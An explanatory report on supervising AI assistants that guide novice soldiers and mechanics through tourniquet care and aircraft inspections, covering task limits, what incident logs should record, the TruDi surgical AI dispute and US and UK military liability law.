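The CAA lets a lone mechanic inspect their own critical work only when nobody could have foreseen the shortage of people. Failing to assign an inspector to the shift does not count as unforeseen. Someone who repeats their own inspection can easily repeat the same mistake, so it helps to change the method, for example by moving the controls instead of looking at the cables again. A mechanic can often leave the aircraft on the ground until an inspector arrives. The Air Force has a warning tag for conditions that could cause injury or damage if ignored, and mechanics can use it even when the AI assistant's battery is dead.

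### Asking a beginner to supervise

All these checks depend on the user, who may be a novice and therefore unlikely to notice wrong guidance. Armed forces have four main ways to deal with this.

| Answer | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Simple physical tests | A result the novice can see or feel | Some steps have no clear or quick test |
| Limits on permitted tasks | Keeps novices away from decisions they cannot check | Leaves the casualty without help beyond the limit |
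| Minimum training | Practice in doing the tests and recognising shock | Takes time, and people forget |
| Remote supervision | Judgement the novice does not have | Needs a connection and a free expert |

Physical tests, such as checking whether a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, should come first because they work offline and don't require the soldier to understand how the AI reached its answer. However, this test can't show whether the wound needed a tourniquet.

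Limits on tasks address part of that gap. Koch and colleagues propose letting every service member reassess, reposition or convert a tourniquet in the first two hours, with a training module of two to three hours that includes practical scenarios. An assistant could enforce the same limits by declining to guide a conversion at hour three unless a medic has taken over. The limits are a matter of judgement because, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, evidence on prolonged tourniquet use is incomplete.

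Remote supervision gave good results when surgeons watched navy corpsmen open an airway, but it may not scale. Suppose one doctor supports 20 soldiers treating casualties from the same attack, and each call takes three minutes. If they all call at the 90-minute mark, the last one waits 57 minutes and reaches the doctor after the two-hour limit. An expert who sees only the cases that the AI flags can also miss mistakes in the cases it doesn't flag.

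A sensible rule would let an assistant guide a novice through a step only if the novice can test the result or an expert is watching. Without an expert, a novice could then apply a tourniquet but not perform most needle procedures. Some commanders would make an exception for a casualty who will otherwise certainly die. This is hard to argue against, but they should decide on such exceptions in advance.

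### What the log has to show

Suppose a casualty loses a leg after a tourniquet has been on for seven hours. The assistant may have used an old guideline, or restarted its timer when the soldier retightened the band. It may have given a correct reminder that the soldier didn't hear, or the soldier may have heard it and had nobody to call. Each cause needs a different correction, and the injury alone doesn't show which one occurred.

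To separate these causes, the log needs:

- the versions of the model, the software and the documents, and the passages behind each instruction;
- the exact words and graphics the user received, because a language model may answer differently if investigators ask again;
- the video or scan that the system was using, with its confidence scores;
- what the user did, including checks, overrides and ignored warnings;
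- the result of each physical check and the name of the person who made it;
- any loss of power, tracking or connection;
- the outcome, which the hospital or workshop has to add later.

All of these entries need times from one reliable clock, and some also belong on paper. CoTCCC wants the casualty card to show when someone applied, reapplied, converted or removed a tourniquet. Koch and colleagues would also record failed conversions, with the time and clinical findings. *Tourniquet Management Beyond the Golden Hour* calls for a revised card with space for these events. For aircraft, the CAA wants the work record to identify who did the task and who inspected it.

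The dispute over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows how hard it is to establish whether a device caused harm without detailed logs. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. By November 2025, the FDA had received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and injuries, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and it denies that there is credible evidence of a causal link (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). Reuters could not verify the claims in lawsuits over the device. A rise in reports may also reflect wider use or more reporting. A log comparing the position on the surgeon's screen with the instrument's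 true position would be much better evidence for either side.

After a serious incident, the unit should preserve the log, and the operators should withdraw the suspect instruction from every device. They should warn everyone else who received it, because another soldier may be following it now. Once investigators know the cause, the authority responsible for the procedure approves new wording, or the supplier corrects the software, and testers add the case to their collection. Users should hear what changed and why.

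The first year of use needs particular attention. Reuters cites researchers who linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43 per cent of which came less than a year after authorisation. Armed forces also need to collect near misses, such as a loose band that a soldier caught by feeling for the pulse. Soldiers will report fewer near misses if they expect the log to be used mainly for punishment. The log may contain a wounded person's medical details and video of a military position, so it needs encryption and a limit on how long it stays on the device.

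### Who answers for the harm?

The user is first in the chain of events but often the least able to prevent the harm. An Air Force mechanic who follows AI-written repair instructions instead of the technical order may face discipline. But under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a service member who honestly tries and fails is not derelict in their duties if the failure comes from ineptitude rather than wilfulness, negligence or culpable inefficiency. A soldier who skipped a hold point out of laziness could be at fault, but one who felt for a pulse and misjudged it probably would not be.

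Commanders and supervisors decide who uses the assistant and with what training. The Air Force makes supervisors responsible for enforcing maintenance discipline, so a supervisor who tells mechanics to skip the manual because the assistant is faster would carry much of the blame. The same should apply to a commander who issues an AI medical assistant to untrained soldiers against the terms of its approval, though it's unclear how a court-martial would treat such a decision in combat.

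The clinical or maintenance authority is responsible for the procedure and for the people it allows to sign for the work. Under the CAA's rules, the authorised person who performs or supervises a task is fully responsible for completing it according to the approved data. Under the CAA's *AMC M.A.402(g) Performance of maintenance*, an authorised person should also check and sign for work by trainees. An AI cannot take on that role, so having an assistant watch the trainee should not replace the signature.

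Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*, US service members generally cannot sue their government for injuries that arise from their service. British law is more open to such claims. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed claims over the equipment and training of soldiers killed in Iraq to proceed towards trial.

The US Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against claims over defective designs in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter escape hatch. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

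A newer case limits how far suppliers can rely on that protection. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016, sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber, for negligent supervision. On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block his claim, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains. Fluor had allegedly failed to follow the military's instructions, so the Court would not treat its conduct as the government's own. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was negligent. In *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster interprets the decision as replacing a broad rule for war zones with a test of whether the government required or authorised the particular conduct.

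If the Army approves the exact words of a tourniquet procedure and the assistant displays them faithfully, but the words are wrong, the supplier has a strong argument that it did what the government directed. If the contract requires approved text and the software drops the condition about shock, the *Hencely* decision makes it easier to sue the supplier. The case is harder when a language model composes a new instruction while meeting every performance target in its contract, because the government approved the system but never saw the sentence that caused the harm. No US court appears to have decided whether a target such as "95 per cent acceptable answers" counts as a reasonably precise specification for AI task guidance.

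Congress could pass a law that restores broader protection for contractors or narrows it further. The three dissenting justices argued that such lawsuits interfere with the government's ability to wage war and could expose sensitive documents. An assistant's log might be the best evidence of what a soldier was told, but it might also show where the unit was, so a court might have to decide the case without the full log.
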